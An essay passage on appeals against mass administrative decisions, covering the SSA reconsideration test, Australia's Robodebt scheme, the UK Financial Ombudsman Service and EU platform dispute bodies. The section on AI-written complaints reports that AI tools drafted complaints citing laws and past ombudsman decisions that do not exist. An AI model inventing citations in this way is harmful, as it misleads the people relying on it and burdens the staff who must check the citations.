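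The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, reported on the early results in 2002. Offices in the test approved more claims at the first decision, with similar accuracy, and appeals reached the hearing offices about 70 days sooner. But the SSA expected more people to take their cases to judges, which would lengthen the queues for hearings and increase spending on hearings and benefits.

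The test also required officials to give claimants facing refusal a chance to discuss their case before the first decision, and to explain that decision more fully. The higher approval rate may therefore have come from better first decisions, so it can't be attributed solely to removing the reconsideration stage. The expected rise in appeals is easier to connect with that removal, because claimants no longer needed a second refusal before they could appeal to a judge.

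The SSA brought reconsideration back in the ten states in 2019 and 2020. The extra spending on benefits during the test counts against dropping reconsideration only if the judges were wrong. If they were right, reconsideration saves money partly because some people who are entitled to benefits give up before a judge hears them.

### The case for internal review

Internal review can still be useful before a dispute reaches a judge. A reviewer can telephone the claimant, find a missing letter and pay her within weeks, without a hearing that she may dread. A 2001 review of British tribunals supported wider use of internal reviews for such reasons, provided that reviewers were as open-minded as a tribunal.

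The early evidence on speed and cost was strong. Tomlinson and Thomas give these averages for the mid-2010s:

| | Internal review | Tribunal appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits: time | 13 days | 125 days |
| Benefits: cost to government | £80 | £592 |
| Immigration: time | 15 days | 230 days |
| Immigration: cost to government | about £80 | £707 |

The speed advantage has since shrunk. The typical PIP reconsideration took 79 days in January 2026, down from 87 the previous October, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*. That may still be much quicker than a tribunal, but a claimant who loses the reconsideration and appeals has to wait for both. In the quarter covered by Benefits and Work, 99,000 benefit appeals were waiting and tribunals cleared 22,000, so clearing the queue at that rate would take more than a year.

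The argument that reviews save money has held up better. The Home Office estimates that administrative reviews saved taxpayers £182 million between 2014 and 2024, after subtracting a £35 million loss on the reviews themselves from £217 million saved on tribunals. This assumes that everyone who asked for a review would otherwise have appealed. If only half would have appealed, the net saving falls to about £74 million (0.5 × 217 − 35), and if roughly 16% would have, the policy breaks even. Reviews therefore probably save public money, although these figures leave out the harm to applicants from long waits and uncorrected mistakes.

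Reconsideration also corrected about 280,000 of 1.4 million decisions (20%) without a tribunal hearing. Some of those corrections would have happened anyway, because the DWP already reviewed a decision whenever someone appealed.

An internal stage could do more good if the organisation learned from it, but the DWP did not routinely tell staff when a tribunal had overturned their reconsiderations. It is also dangerous to rely on people to complain. When Concentrix, a private company, checked tax credit claims for the tax authority, about 90% of requests for reconsideration succeeded. Both organisations treated this as routine and did not try to improve the first decisions for people who never asked for a reconsideration. If nine in ten appeals against an AI agent's decisions succeed, the company using it should stop it from making that kind of decision until the company has found the cause.

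The DWP's concessions are the best evidence that its internal check could work without claimants having to apply a second time. When claimants appealed after a review of an existing PIP award, the DWP changed 45% of the decisions in their favour before a hearing, even though it had already reconsidered them. New evidence may explain some of these reversals, and the prospect of defending a weak decision in front of a judge others. Either way, the DWP made the corrections itself, but only among the 37% of people who asked a second time.

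## How Australia's Robodebt scheme survived the appeals it lost

A huge Australian debt programme, nicknamed Robodebt, used software to claim back supposed overpayments of welfare benefits between 2015 and 2020. It used simple arithmetic, not AI, but it could put someone in debt without any official looking at the case. Officials kept using the programme's method even though they knew tribunal members were rejecting it, whereas Britain's benefits department did not routinely tell staff when a tribunal had overturned their decisions.

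### How averaging produced false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often the whole financial year. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, used software to divide that sum evenly across the fortnights in the period. If the average was too high for the benefit someone had received in a fortnight, the software treated them as overpaid.

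Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. The full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 in that fortnight.

| While she was out of work | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
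| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$175 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$2,275 |

She received A$7,800, which was the correct amount. DHS would have claimed back A$5,525 and added a 10% penalty, for a total of about A$6,080. Averaging works for someone with the same pay all year, but many people on benefits have casual work or move in and out of jobs.

DHS had long compared its records with the tax office's and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Its staff examined about 20,000 files a year, contacted the people concerned and could make employers supply pay details. From September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 letters a week, and the people who received them had to go online and disprove the figures.

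The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme described how hard this was, in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). People needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed. DHS deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters, and many letters went to old addresses. Other people logged in and confirmed their annual income because the total was correct, but DHS had not warned them that it would average that total. By late January 2017, the online system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through it. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people could not easily see what to dispute.

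Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the total at 794,000 debts with no legal basis, raised against 526,000 people.

### How each successful appeal stayed private

Someone who disputed a debt first asked for an internal review. If she had found her payslips, the reviewer could replace the averaged income with her real earnings. But if she objected to averaging itself, she was asking the department to reject its own policy. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the internal reviews, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a key 2017 tribunal ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

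The next step was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department. At its first level, a tribunal member heard the case in private, usually with only the claimant present. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) reports that members questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted averaging in about 114. The department therefore lost on this question in 79% of these decisions. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission also found that the 114 decisions had not considered the relevant law in the way the best-known ruling against averaging did.

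Terry Carney, the law professor who later wrote the 2026 article, made that ruling as a tribunal member in March 2017. He put several legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written answer skipped two of his questions and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaged tax data could not prove a debt and ruled the same way in four more cases that year.

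These rulings helped the people who had appealed, but hardly anyone else:

1. DHS did what the tribunal directed in the individual case, such as obtaining better evidence of the person's pay.
2. It did not appeal. The claimant had won, so she had no reason to appeal either.
3. The first level of the tribunal did not publish its decisions. The second level usually did, but these cases never got there.
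4. DHS did not mention the rulings in later cases, so the next claimant could not rely on them.
5. DHS continued averaging, on the ground that tribunal members disagreed about it.

A second-level ruling would have been public, though not binding on later tribunal members as a court's ruling would be, and the losing side could have taken the legal question to the Federal Court. Officials understood this danger and warned, in a May 2018 recommendation against appealing, that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

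The department also had a financial reason to accept its losses rather than risk a public defeat. Carney's figures of A$1.751 billion and 794,000 debts give an average debt of about A$2,200. Cancelling 431 average debts would have cost less than A$1 million, while a single public defeat could endanger the whole A$1.751 billion. The patients in *Lokken* accuse their insurer of a similar tactic, paying the few claims that get close to a final decision.

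DHS was right that tribunal members disagreed, and a government does not have to abandon a large programme whenever one member rules against it. But disagreement over an important point of law is a reason to appeal, and officials were supposed to consider appealing under DHS's own litigation principles. DHS lawyers had reviewed the adverse rulings and found no legal error. If the rulings contained no error, DHS had no good reason to keep using the method they rejected. Social security law also required the head of the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, to have due regard to tribunal decisions. The Royal Commission found that nobody had passed the adverse rulings on to that official.

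In September 2017, Carney learned that he would not get another term on the tribunal. The Royal Commission did not find enough evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Carney was now free to criticise the scheme publicly, and in 2018 he published an article on why averaging was unlawful. The article and another tribunal ruling led DSS to ask an outside law firm for advice. In August 2018, the firm advised in a draft that the method was not permissible. DSS did not have the advice finalised or act on it.

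### What the Ombudsman was not told

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who covers federal agencies, began an investigation in January 2017 after widespread reports of false debts. The Ombudsman could examine the whole system, including its legality, instead of deciding one person's case at a time.

DSS's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. DSS first gave the Ombudsman newer advice, written in 2017, that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". The newer advice cited no statute or court decision.

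When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed over the 2014 document with a false explanation. It claimed that the scheme had since changed to let people correct the tax data, and that this had settled the lawyers' concerns, but the plan had always included this opportunity. The Royal Commission found that DSS had also withheld the instructions given to the lawyers in 2014, which would have shown that the explanation was false.

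The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. The Commission did not refer her for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence. It also found that one other official engaged in corrupt conduct in connection with the scheme's preparation in 2015, and cleared the other four people it investigated.

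In his April 2017 report, Acting Ombudsman Richard Glenn criticised the system's usability and transparency and said better planning and testing could have reduced many of its problems, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink’s automated debt system* (2017). But he concluded that the system's rules matched the law and that its debts were accurate given the available information. However, even a correctly calculated average may not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

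Deception explains only part of this failure. Before Glenn published his report, his office had two contradictory pieces of legal advice and a weak explanation for the difference. The office chose not to raise the question of legality in the report, to which DHS staff had contributed a good deal. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful, so the investigation left critics worse off than if it had never happened. The report would have done less harm if it had included a statement that the legal question was unresolved.

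The Ombudsman's office raised the question of legality again in 2018, but DHS persuaded it to leave the issue out of its follow-up report. In that report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" on the earlier recommendations, while DHS was still averaging income.

Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, concluded in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". She found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and criticised the Ombudsman's office and the tribunal for failing to hinder it.

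### The court cases that ended it

In 2019, two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish the debt. DHS recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. At the lawyers' suggestion, it also asked the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, for advice. In September, the Solicitor-General confirmed that averaged data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings.

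The government therefore settled the second case, *Amato*, and on 27 November 2019 accepted a public court declaration that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. Eight days earlier, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling, the minister had announced that DHS would stop raising debts from averaged data alone.

Other recipients had started a class action on the day of the minister's announcement. Cancelling one claimant's debt could not end a case brought for everyone. In May 2020, the Solicitor-General advised the government that it was bound to lose on the claim for repayment, and it then announced refunds.

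| | What the government paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds announced in 2020 | Money already collected from about 381,000 people | A$746 million |
| Class action settlement, November 2020 | Compensation on top of the refunds | A$112 million |
| Further settlement, September 2025 | More compensation | A$475 million |

Refunds and cancelled debts came to A$1.751 billion. The Royal Commission uncovered evidence that some senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and an appeal based on that evidence led to the 2025 settlement. North Coast Voices' *Robodebt State of Play in Sept 2024* (2024) reproduces the law firm's announcement of the appeal. Including costs, the settlement came to A$548.5 million, and the Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. Parliament then had to pass another law so that the payments would not reduce people's current benefits. That law received royal assent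 on 18 September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

The refunds went to people who had never appealed. They also covered debts that DHS had based only partly on averaging, so some people who really had been overpaid probably got money back. The alternative was to ask hundreds of thousands of people again for old payslips.

### The reforms in force by late 2026

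Parliament replaced the old tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal in October 2024. Its president must publish decisions he or she considers legally significant or important for policy, and must inform ministers of systemic problems. The tribunal can compel a department to attend a hearing. It also has a Guidance and Appeals Panel for important questions, and most other members must take the panel's guidance into account in similar cases. Parliament also revived the Administrative Review Council, which had lost its funding in 2015. The council monitors the whole system of administrative decisions and appeals.

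Kyrou, a judge who led the old tribunal, predicted while the bill was before Parliament that these measures would have made the issue public by about March 2017. He is probably right about publication, since the president must now publish rulings like Carney's. The panel is less certain to help. Parliament later changed the bill to keep two levels of tribunal review for social security, and the Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper* asks whether the restrictions on taking these cases to the panel are appropriate. Kyrou also accepted that a department could avoid a panel ruling by settling the case. The president could still alert ministers and the Council, but none of the five reforms Kyrou described directly requires a department to reopen the cases of people who did not appeal.

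The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman's investigations, that the Ombudsman have a stronger power to obtain information, and that a log be kept of the Ombudsman's communications with the department under investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman are now in place. These changes make it harder for a department to hide documents, but the Ombudsman still has to be willing to question the department's legal advice.

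Rules for automated decisions are the least complete. The Royal Commission wanted a consistent legal framework with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and published algorithms. By early December 2026, Parliament had not passed one. Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill in September that would require risk assessments and explanations, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General is leading the government's own work on regulation. From 10 December 2026, a change to privacy law will require organisations to disclose some automated decisions in their privacy policies, but Carney notes that they will not have to explain how the systems work.

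The government planned to resume some of its harshest automated welfare penalties in late October, after suspending them for more than two years over IT errors and failures to follow social security policy. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the responsible department promised IT changes and better training, while welfare advocates said the government had not shown that it had fixed the unlawful decisions. Suspending a faulty system was a better response than DHS's in 2017, but the people affected need a way to check the repairs before it restarts.

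Carney tests the reforms by imagining a legal scheme that has all of Robodebt's other features, such as one that repeats a mathematical mistake. He concludes that people can again get individual errors corrected, but that the reforms neglect errors across a whole system. Similarly, a private insurer that wrongly infers that customers with solar panels were away from home may not be breaking any law, so a court might never order it to change its method.

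### What should happen after one appeal succeeds

When an appeal succeeds, the reviewer should record whether the reason could apply to other people. A clerk's error in typing one payslip affects only that case, but if income averaging cannot prove what someone earned, every debt calculated that way is in doubt. The organisation should not make this judgement alone, because it saves money by treating every successful appeal as a one-off.

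When the reason for a ruling could apply to others, the organisation should have a short deadline, perhaps 28 days, to either accept the ruling for everyone or challenge it before a body that can settle the question publicly. Until then, it should stop using the disputed method for new decisions and pause collecting money based on it. The Royal Commission recommended pausing recovery for people who are disputing a debt. Recovery should also be paused for people who have not appealed, since they may not know that the method is in doubt.

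If the organisation accepts the ruling or loses its challenge, it should find and correct similar cases without waiting for anyone to apply. The search is easier if the software records which data and rules led to each decision. In the burst-pipe case, the insurer should look for every refusal that relied on low electricity readings, since it may not know which customers have solar panels. Some of those homes really were empty, so the insurer would have to recheck each claim itself. A general refund like Australia's is fairer when a recheck would depend on evidence that people have probably thrown away.

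The main objection is that one reviewer may be wrong. An organisation with hundreds of reviewers could receive contradictory rulings, and reversing thousands of decisions because of the first would be reckless. The first ruling should therefore lead to a pause and a prompt answer from a more senior body. A mistaken pause in debt collection does little harm, because the organisation can collect the money later. Pausing a fraud check could do more harm, so staff could instead decide those cases themselves until the question is settled.

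Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* argues that an auditor or ombudsman should examine the whole system, because individual appeals favour people with more money and leave the system's faults uncorrected. Robodebt supports the claim that appeals leave faults uncorrected. But the Ombudsman examined the whole scheme and failed to identify the flaw that individual tribunal members had found in ordinary appeals. An organisation needs audits to find mistakes that nobody appeals, but it should also act on what its appeals have already found.

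Finally, the duty has to cover appeals that the organisation concedes. Otherwise, it can do what DHS tried in *Masterton* and cancel one person's debt before anyone rules on the method. If it concedes several appeals on the same ground, it should have to explain why and check the similar cases, as it would if it had lost.

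## The British Financial Ombudsman and research on ombudsmen

The Australian Ombudsman could investigate all of Robodebt but could not order the department to cancel any debts. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service has roughly the reverse powers. It decides individual customers' disputes, and a bank that loses must comply, but it has little power over a bank's general methods. Parliament set it up under a law passed in 2000 to settle complaints about banks, insurers, lenders and other financial firms without going to court.

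### A frozen account, step by step

Suppose a bank's AI agent freezes a woman's current account because a stranger has sent her £9,000. The stranger was paying for a car she had sold, and her rent is due on Friday.

Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* explains that customers must normally use a firm's own complaints procedure before going to the ombudsman. A bank generally has eight weeks to give its final answer, or 15 working days for some complaints about payments. If it rejects the complaint sooner, the customer can go to the ombudsman immediately and usually has six months to do so. The customer can also go to the ombudsman if the eight weeks pass without an answer.

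She files her case online or by telephone and pays nothing. An investigator collects evidence from both sides and gives a first view. British law may forbid a bank from telling a customer that it suspects money laundering, so the bank's reply may have given almost no reasons. But the bank can show the investigator its reasons in confidence, and the investigator can compare them with the receipt for the car.

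Either side can reject the first view and ask an ombudsman for a final decision. Only the customer can then choose whether to accept that decision. If she accepts it, it binds the bank, which may have to release the account, pay interest and compensate her for the trouble. If she rejects it, she can still sue.

The Financial Ombudsman Service can give urgent cases priority, but a complaint does not unfreeze an account, so the process does little for a customer whose rent is due on Friday. Where the law allows, the bank could release enough money for rent and food while it checks the payment.

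### Eight weeks, whether or not the bank replies

A bank gets the first chance to correct its mistake, but after eight weeks the customer can go to the ombudsman even if the bank hasn't answered. Britain's benefits department, by contrast, can keep someone from the next stage by answering slowly. Unlike American patients and prisoners, the bank's customer doesn't have to show that the internal procedure was futile or unavailable.

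Firms settle most disputes at this stage. Credit Connect's *Financial services complaints rise to 1.87m* (2026) reports that firms received 1.87 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and upheld 55.5%. That is far higher than the 20% success rate of benefit reconsiderations, but many of these complaints are about rude staff or slow service, for which a firm can easily apologise.

Firms received about 3.7 million complaints in 2025 and rejected roughly 1.6 million. The ombudsman received 214,872 cases in the year to March 2026. Even if all of these followed a rejection, only about 13% of rejected customers went to the ombudsman. Some of the rest had no valid complaint, and others presumably gave up, as many disability claimants do.

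Automatic forwarding would cover the people who give up, but it would send around 1.6 million cases a year to a service that resolves about 224,000. It could work for a narrow group of serious decisions, such as account closures and long freezes.

Regulators can also suspend the eight-week deadline. Many drivers have complained about commission that lenders secretly paid to car dealers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, paused the handling of these complaints while it worked out an industry-wide response. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026), 92,956 of its 157,990 open cases could not go forward at the end of that year, mostly cases about car loans. A pause can be worthwhile if it leads to a scheme that pays everyone on the same terms, including people who never complained.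 But a pause with no end date makes people wait indefinitely, which the deadline normally prevents.

### Making the firm pay for the review

From April 2026, the Financial Ombudsman Service charges firms £680 for each case, on top of an £86 million levy on the industry. The firm pays even if it wins, but it gets a discount when the losing customer used a professional representative.

The fee gives a bank a reason to settle early, and that reason is stronger when more customers take their complaints to the ombudsman. Suppose a bank cares only about money and the ombudsman upholds 30% of complaints. If a customer with a claim worth V is certain to go to the ombudsman, refusing her costs the bank 0.3V + £680 on average, so the bank saves money by paying any claim below about £970 (680 ÷ 0.7).

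If only 13% of refused customers appeal, the average cost of refusing falls to 0.13 × (0.3V + £680). Paying a claim then costs the bank less than refusing it only if the claim is below about £92. So a fee on the decision-maker does not make up for a low appeal rate, because the decision-maker pays it only when somebody appeals.

The calculation leaves out the staff time a case takes and any worry about the regulator, both of which would push the bank towards settling. It is also the same for good and bad claims, so a bank might pay a hopeless £60 claim to avoid the fee. That is unfair to the bank and invites more such claims.

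### Volumes and waiting times

The uphold rates below are the share of cases in which the customer got a better result than the firm had offered. They come from the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*, and the other figures come from the annual report.

| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | 305,918 | 214,872 |
| Cases resolved | 227,445 | 224,261 |
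| Uphold rate | 34% | 30% |
| Resolved within three months, excluding car loan commission | 42% | 46% |
| Cost per resolved case | £1,029 | £1,175 |

The service resolved 77% of cases within six months in 2025/26. The annual report gives the previous year's figure as 72% in one place and 83% in another, so it is unclear whether the share rose or fell. The six months start only when the service turns an enquiry into a case, so the woman with the frozen account could wait eight weeks for her bank and then nearly six months for the ombudsman, and her case would still count as resolved within six months.

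The cost of £1,175 per case is about twice that of a benefit appeal to a tribunal in the mid-2010s. Prices have risen since then, and some financial disputes are complicated, but informal justice is not automatically cheap. Part of the recent increase in cost is due to better filtering, because customers and their representatives withdrew or abandoned fewer cases, and those had been the cheapest to close.

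Demand is rising again. The service had planned for 199,000 new cases in 2026/27 but received 110,500 in the first six months, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (2026). It expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28, 27% more than in 2025/26, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28* (2026).

### Charging professional representatives

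Some customers use a claims company or law firm, which can take up to 30% of their compensation. Until 2025, these representatives paid the ombudsman nothing and lost little by sending in weak cases. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives* reviews the first year of a fee that began in April 2025. Representatives paid £250 for each case after their first ten and got £175 back if the customer won. Since April 2026, they have paid £80 if the customer wins and £260 if the customer loses, with an annual allowance of £2,000.

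Before the charge, representatives brought half of all new cases. Their share then fell to 18% or 24%, depending on which of the service's figures you use. The share of their cases that the service upheld rose from 25% to 37% in the first nine months, and the share that were abandoned fell from 19% to 1%, though many cases were still open.

The success rate of complaints to the Financial Ombudsman rose after the charge took effect, which suggests that the charge kept out mostly weak cases. By contrast, the success rate of American prisoners' lawsuits fell when Congress restricted them. Individuals can still complain to the Ombudsman for free.

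Representatives have probably brought fewer good cases too. Leaving out car loans, they brought about 78,000 fewer cases than the year before, and withdrawn or abandoned cases account for only about 27,000 of that fall. If one in ten of the other 51,000 was sound, about 5,000 customers with good cases had to complain for themselves or got nothing. Direct cases rose by 14%, so some did complain themselves. The charge did not cause all of the fall, since there was an unusual rush of complaints about unaffordable loans the previous year.

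Representatives told the service that they now drop low-value cases, and that some vulnerable people will not complain without help. Financial firms want the charge raised, many of them to the £680 that firms pay. In *Financial Ombudsman Service (FOS) Annual Plans and Budget 2026/27 Consultation*, Which? asks the service to monitor what happens to vulnerable customers in particular. The service spent £350,000 advertising that people can use it directly, which is a sensible thing to do alongside a charge of this kind.

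### Complaints written with AI

The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told an FCA review in February that, based on a small, early sample, AI had probably contributed to as many as 35% of customers' replies to its investigators' first views. Some of these replies were clearer than the customer could have managed alone, especially where language was a barrier. Others cited laws and past ombudsman decisions that do not exist, and staff had to check the citations. Customers who relied heavily on AI also seemed less willing to accept a first view, so more cases went to an ombudsman. Some professional representatives answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages.

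Firms also receive long, authoritative-looking complaints with little evidence behind them, according to Buck (2026), the chief executive of a financial group, in *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation*. In New Zealand, the ombudsman scheme FSCL investigated 532 disputes in 2025/26, 49% more than the year before, and named AI and a difficult economy among the causes of the increase.

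This evidence doesn't show how many extra complaints AI produces. New cases in Britain fell by 30% in the year the service noticed the problem, mostly for other reasons. An effect on the time each case takes is more plausible. The service now offers customers guidelines on using AI and a form that asks for the facts it needs. It says it wants customers to describe what happened in their own words. In the frozen account example, three honest sentences and a receipt would be enough.

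The service had received very few complaints about firms' own use of AI, but that is weak evidence that firms use it well. The woman with the frozen account, for example, knows that her card has stopped working but may not know that an AI agent stopped it. The service has asked the FCA to make firms explain how AI contributed to a decision, and to clarify what records firms must keep and how a customer can reach a human.

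### Firms' objections and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

Firms dislike paying £680 for a case they win. The usual defence of the fee is that the industry as a whole benefits from a cheap alternative to court, but that benefit does little for a small firm facing a baseless complaint. The service plans to charge less for cases that end early. This would also give firms a second chance to settle after they see the investigator's first view.

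A more serious complaint is that decisions are unpredictable. By law, an ombudsman must decide what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case", and firms say this lets the service create standards that the FCA never set. TheCityUK's *Our response to the HM Treasury review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2025), written for the finance industry, describes this as acting as a "quasi-regulator". Consumer groups reply that the service is useful because ombudsmen are free to consider each person's circumstances.

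The government largely sided with the firms. HM Treasury's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026) sets out changes that need an Act of Parliament:

- An ombudsman must find that a firm acted fairly if it met the relevant FCA rules, as the FCA intended them.
- Where those rules are ambiguous, the ombudsman must ask the FCA, which has 30 days to respond.
- Customers generally cannot complain about events more than ten years old.
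- The FCA can more easily pause complaints and set up compensation schemes when a problem affects large numbers of people.

The bill had passed the House of Lords and was before the Commons in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

In Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*, Lord Sikka objects that ombudsmen would have to favour firms that "ticked the right boxes". The Treasury answers that ombudsmen will still examine all the circumstances to decide whether a firm met its obligations, and that the Treasury can exempt some of the broadest rules from the new test.

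For AI agents, a lot depends on how the rule is worded. FCA rules already forbid insurers to reject claims unreasonably, so the homeowner with the solar panels could still argue that low electricity readings were a poor reason to refuse her. A customer is worse off where the rules only prescribe steps. A bank's agent might do every required check and still freeze the wrong account, and an appeal ought to be able to correct that decision even though the bank followed the rules.

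Some changes did not need to wait for Parliament. TLT's *FOS confirms major overhaul of the complaints process* (2026) lists new grounds for dismissing complaints, in force since 1 October, and describes a pilot registration stage, in which staff check that a case is ready before passing it to an investigator. HSF Kramer's *FOS confirms next phase of redress system reforms* notes that complaints take over three weeks longer, on average, to get a first assessment when important information is missing. The registration stage should shorten investigations, but the service ought to count time spent in it as waiting time. Otherwise, reported waiting times could fall while customers wait just as long.

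The government refused to let anyone appeal against an ombudsman's decision on its merits. A court can review the decision, but the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2026), who handles complaints about the regulators, notes that judges usually examine how the ombudsman reached it, not the facts of the dispute. The law firm Osborne Clarke calls the missing appeal a material gap for firms. The Treasury replies that any appeal would conflict with a quick and cheap service.

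The Treasury is plainly right about a £400 dispute, because an appeal would cost more than the claim and a bank could use it to wear down a customer who had already won. But some cases involve hundreds of thousands of pounds, and one official's mistake in such a case can badly damage a small firm. A right of appeal above a high threshold, with the firm paying both sides' costs, would address most of this concern without affecting ordinary customers.

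### What researchers have found about ombudsmen

Most ombudsmen oversee public bodies and cannot give orders. In *Coercion, Cooperation, and Control*, Marc Hertogh (2001) asked whether they still change how officials work. In case studies, he compared how Dutch public bodies responded to administrative court judgments and to reports by the National Ombudsman, who can only make recommendations. The courts mostly relied on coercion, and the ombudsman on discussion and persuasion. Hertogh found that the ombudsman had more influence on policy than the courts.

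This makes sense because a court may rule only that an agency broke the law in one case, while an ombudsman can discuss with officials what they should do differently next time. But a few case studies cannot show how often this happens, and courts and ombudsmen receive different disputes. An ombudsman who cooperates with officials can also become too ready to accept what they say, as happened with Robodebt.

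For *Trusting the Middle-Man* (2016), Naomi Creutzfeldt surveyed recent users of public and private ombudsman schemes in Britain, France and Germany. Her related article, *What Do We Expect from an Ombudsman?* (2016), identifies four roles that British and German users hoped an ombudsman would play: interpreter, advocate, ally and instrument. At least two of these hopes are likely to be disappointed, because an ombudsman has to be impartial. Someone who expects an ally may take the first difficult question as a betrayal. Staff can prevent some of this disappointment by explaining their role in the first conversation.

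Creutzfeldt and Ben Bradford (2016), in *Dispute Resolution Outside of Courts*, used survey answers from British users to examine why people accept decisions. Users who thought the process had been fair were more willing to accept the result, and this was not just because winners were happier. The survey cannot show which caused which, since people who lose may also remember staff as having treated them worse. The Financial Ombudsman Service gives a similar caution about its own surveys, in which 59% of customers who complained directly had confidence in the service.

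Decent treatment is worth having in any case, but it is a poor measure of whether an appeal channel corrects mistakes. A company could train its chatbot to be patient and respectful while confirming every refusal, and customers might well still rate the process highly.

Some people never accept an ombudsman's decision. *The 'Ombuds Watchers'* (Gill and Creutzfeldt, 2018) is a qualitative study of people who had complained to British public service ombudsmen, were deeply dissatisfied, and joined others online to campaign against the ombudsmen. These critics believed that the schemes favoured public bodies and that nobody held the ombudsmen to account. They are a small group who chose to protest, so their views don't show how most users feel, and their anger doesn't prove that their complaints were justified. They are still worth listening to because they read decisions more closely than almost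 anyone else and may spot patterns that a satisfaction survey would miss.

### Orders, recommendations and investigations without a complaint

A recommendation works only if the organisation fears the consequences of ignoring it. A government department may have to explain itself to Parliament and the press, but it can still refuse. In December 2024, British ministers accepted an ombudsman's finding that officials had been too slow to write to women about a rise in their pension age, but rejected the recommended compensation. A bank that owes one customer £400 has even less to fear from publicity, so binding decisions make more sense in such cases. The independent bodies that settle disputes with social media platforms in the European Union cannot make binding decisions.

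The drawback of binding decisions is that a firm that must pay has more reason to dispute every document and demand an appeal, and the ombudsman has to apply clearer rules. Binding decisions also suit some remedies better than others. An ombudsman can order a bank to unfreeze an account and check within days that it has done so. Telling the bank how to redesign its fraud detection would require technical knowledge that few caseworkers have, so discussion of the kind Hertogh described may work better there. An ombudsman could reasonably have the power both to give orders about the customer's money and to make recommendations about the system.

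Many public ombudsmen can open investigations on their own initiative to find mistakes that nobody reports. They might start from news reports, a cluster of similar cases or a warning from a charity, then examine a sample of files, question the organisation and publish their findings. Northern Ireland's public services ombudsman investigated Personal Independence Payment this way. Her 2021 report drew on claimants' files and found systemic maladministration, because officials and their contractor too often failed to seek or use evidence from people who knew the claimant's condition. Some claimants had to go as far as an appeal before anyone considered that evidence properly.

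The Financial Ombudsman Service has no such role. It passes wider problems to the FCA, and the bill would require it to do so. This arrangement depends on the ombudsman recognising a pattern in the few cases that reach it. If a bank's AI agent wrongly freezes 5,000 accounts and releases most of them within a week, perhaps 20 customers will complain to the ombudsman, and a different investigator may handle each complaint.

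## Appeals against social media platforms in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, lets social media users in the European Union take a dispute with a platform to an independent body for free, much as British bank customers can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. But the platform does not have to follow the body's decision. The disputes are about decisions that platforms make by the million and often automate.

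### From a suspended account to an outside decision

Suppose a platform's software mistakes a photograph of a clay figure for nudity and suspends the account of the potter who posted it. She sells most of her work through that account.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform that restricts a user's content or account to send the user a statement of reasons. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, explains that the platform must also tell the user how to challenge the decision through its own complaints system, an outside dispute body or the courts.

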